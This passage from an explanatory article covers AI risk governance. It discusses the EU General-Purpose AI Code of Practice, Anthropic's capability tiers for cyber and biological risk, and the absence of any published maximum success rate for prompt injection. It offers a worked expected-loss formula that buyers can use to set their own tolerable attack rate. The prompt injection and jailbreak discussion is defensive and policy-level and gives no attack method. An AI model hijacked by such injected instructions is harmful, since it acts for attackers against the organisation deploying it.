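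The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to state in advance how they will determine whether a model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, are acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers, leave a margin for error, and go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model, or withdrawing it.

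Here too, the company writes the criteria. To meet the code and similar rules, Anthropic uses two tiers of cyberattack ability. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful help with known methods of attack, and one in the upper tier can carry out whole operations on its own and invent new methods. Anthropic placed the model behind Fable 5.1 in the lower tier but noted that it was getting closer to the upper one. The tiers do not set a rate at which safeguards may fail, although the code does require safeguards to withstand jailbreak attempts.

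Even a company with written tiers may not have said which result would move a model into the next tier. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing what teams had done with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the new model had not reached the next biological threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision, and described such assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes". If Anthropic had named a number before the exercise, readers could tell whether the test could have affected the release.

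### Is there a limit for prompt injection?

The code requires every signatory to assess systemic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It does not list prompt injection as a separate risk. No published law, technical standard or developer policy appears to set a maximum success rate for prompt injection.

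The NCSC's advice leaves the decision to the organisation that uses the system. David C suggested that an organisation not use a language model if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, but he gave no figure for what is tolerable. He advised buyers to distrust suppliers that promise to stop prompt injection and to prefer those that understand how their products reduce it. VentureBeat reported that corporate buyers have begun to ask for attack success rates, but there is little public evidence that any buyer has cancelled or postponed a purchase because of one.

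A single limit for everyone would make little sense, because agents differ in how much harm a hijacker could do with them, and it would tempt developers to choose an easy test. But a company can work out a limit for itself by rearranging the equation for expected loss:

$$\text{highest acceptable success rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable loss per year}}{\text{attacks per year} \times \text{average loss per success}}$$

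The company in the earlier example, with 3,650 attacks a year and a loss of £1,000 per success, could accept a success rate of up to about 1.4% if it were willing to lose £50,000 a year. It could write that limit into a contract, along with the test the supplier must use and a requirement to repeat the test after every update. The company would also need to review the limit regularly. If attackers tripled their attempts, the same budget would allow a success rate of only about 0.46%, and the company would have to remove some permissions from an agent that had passed at 1% or take it out of service.
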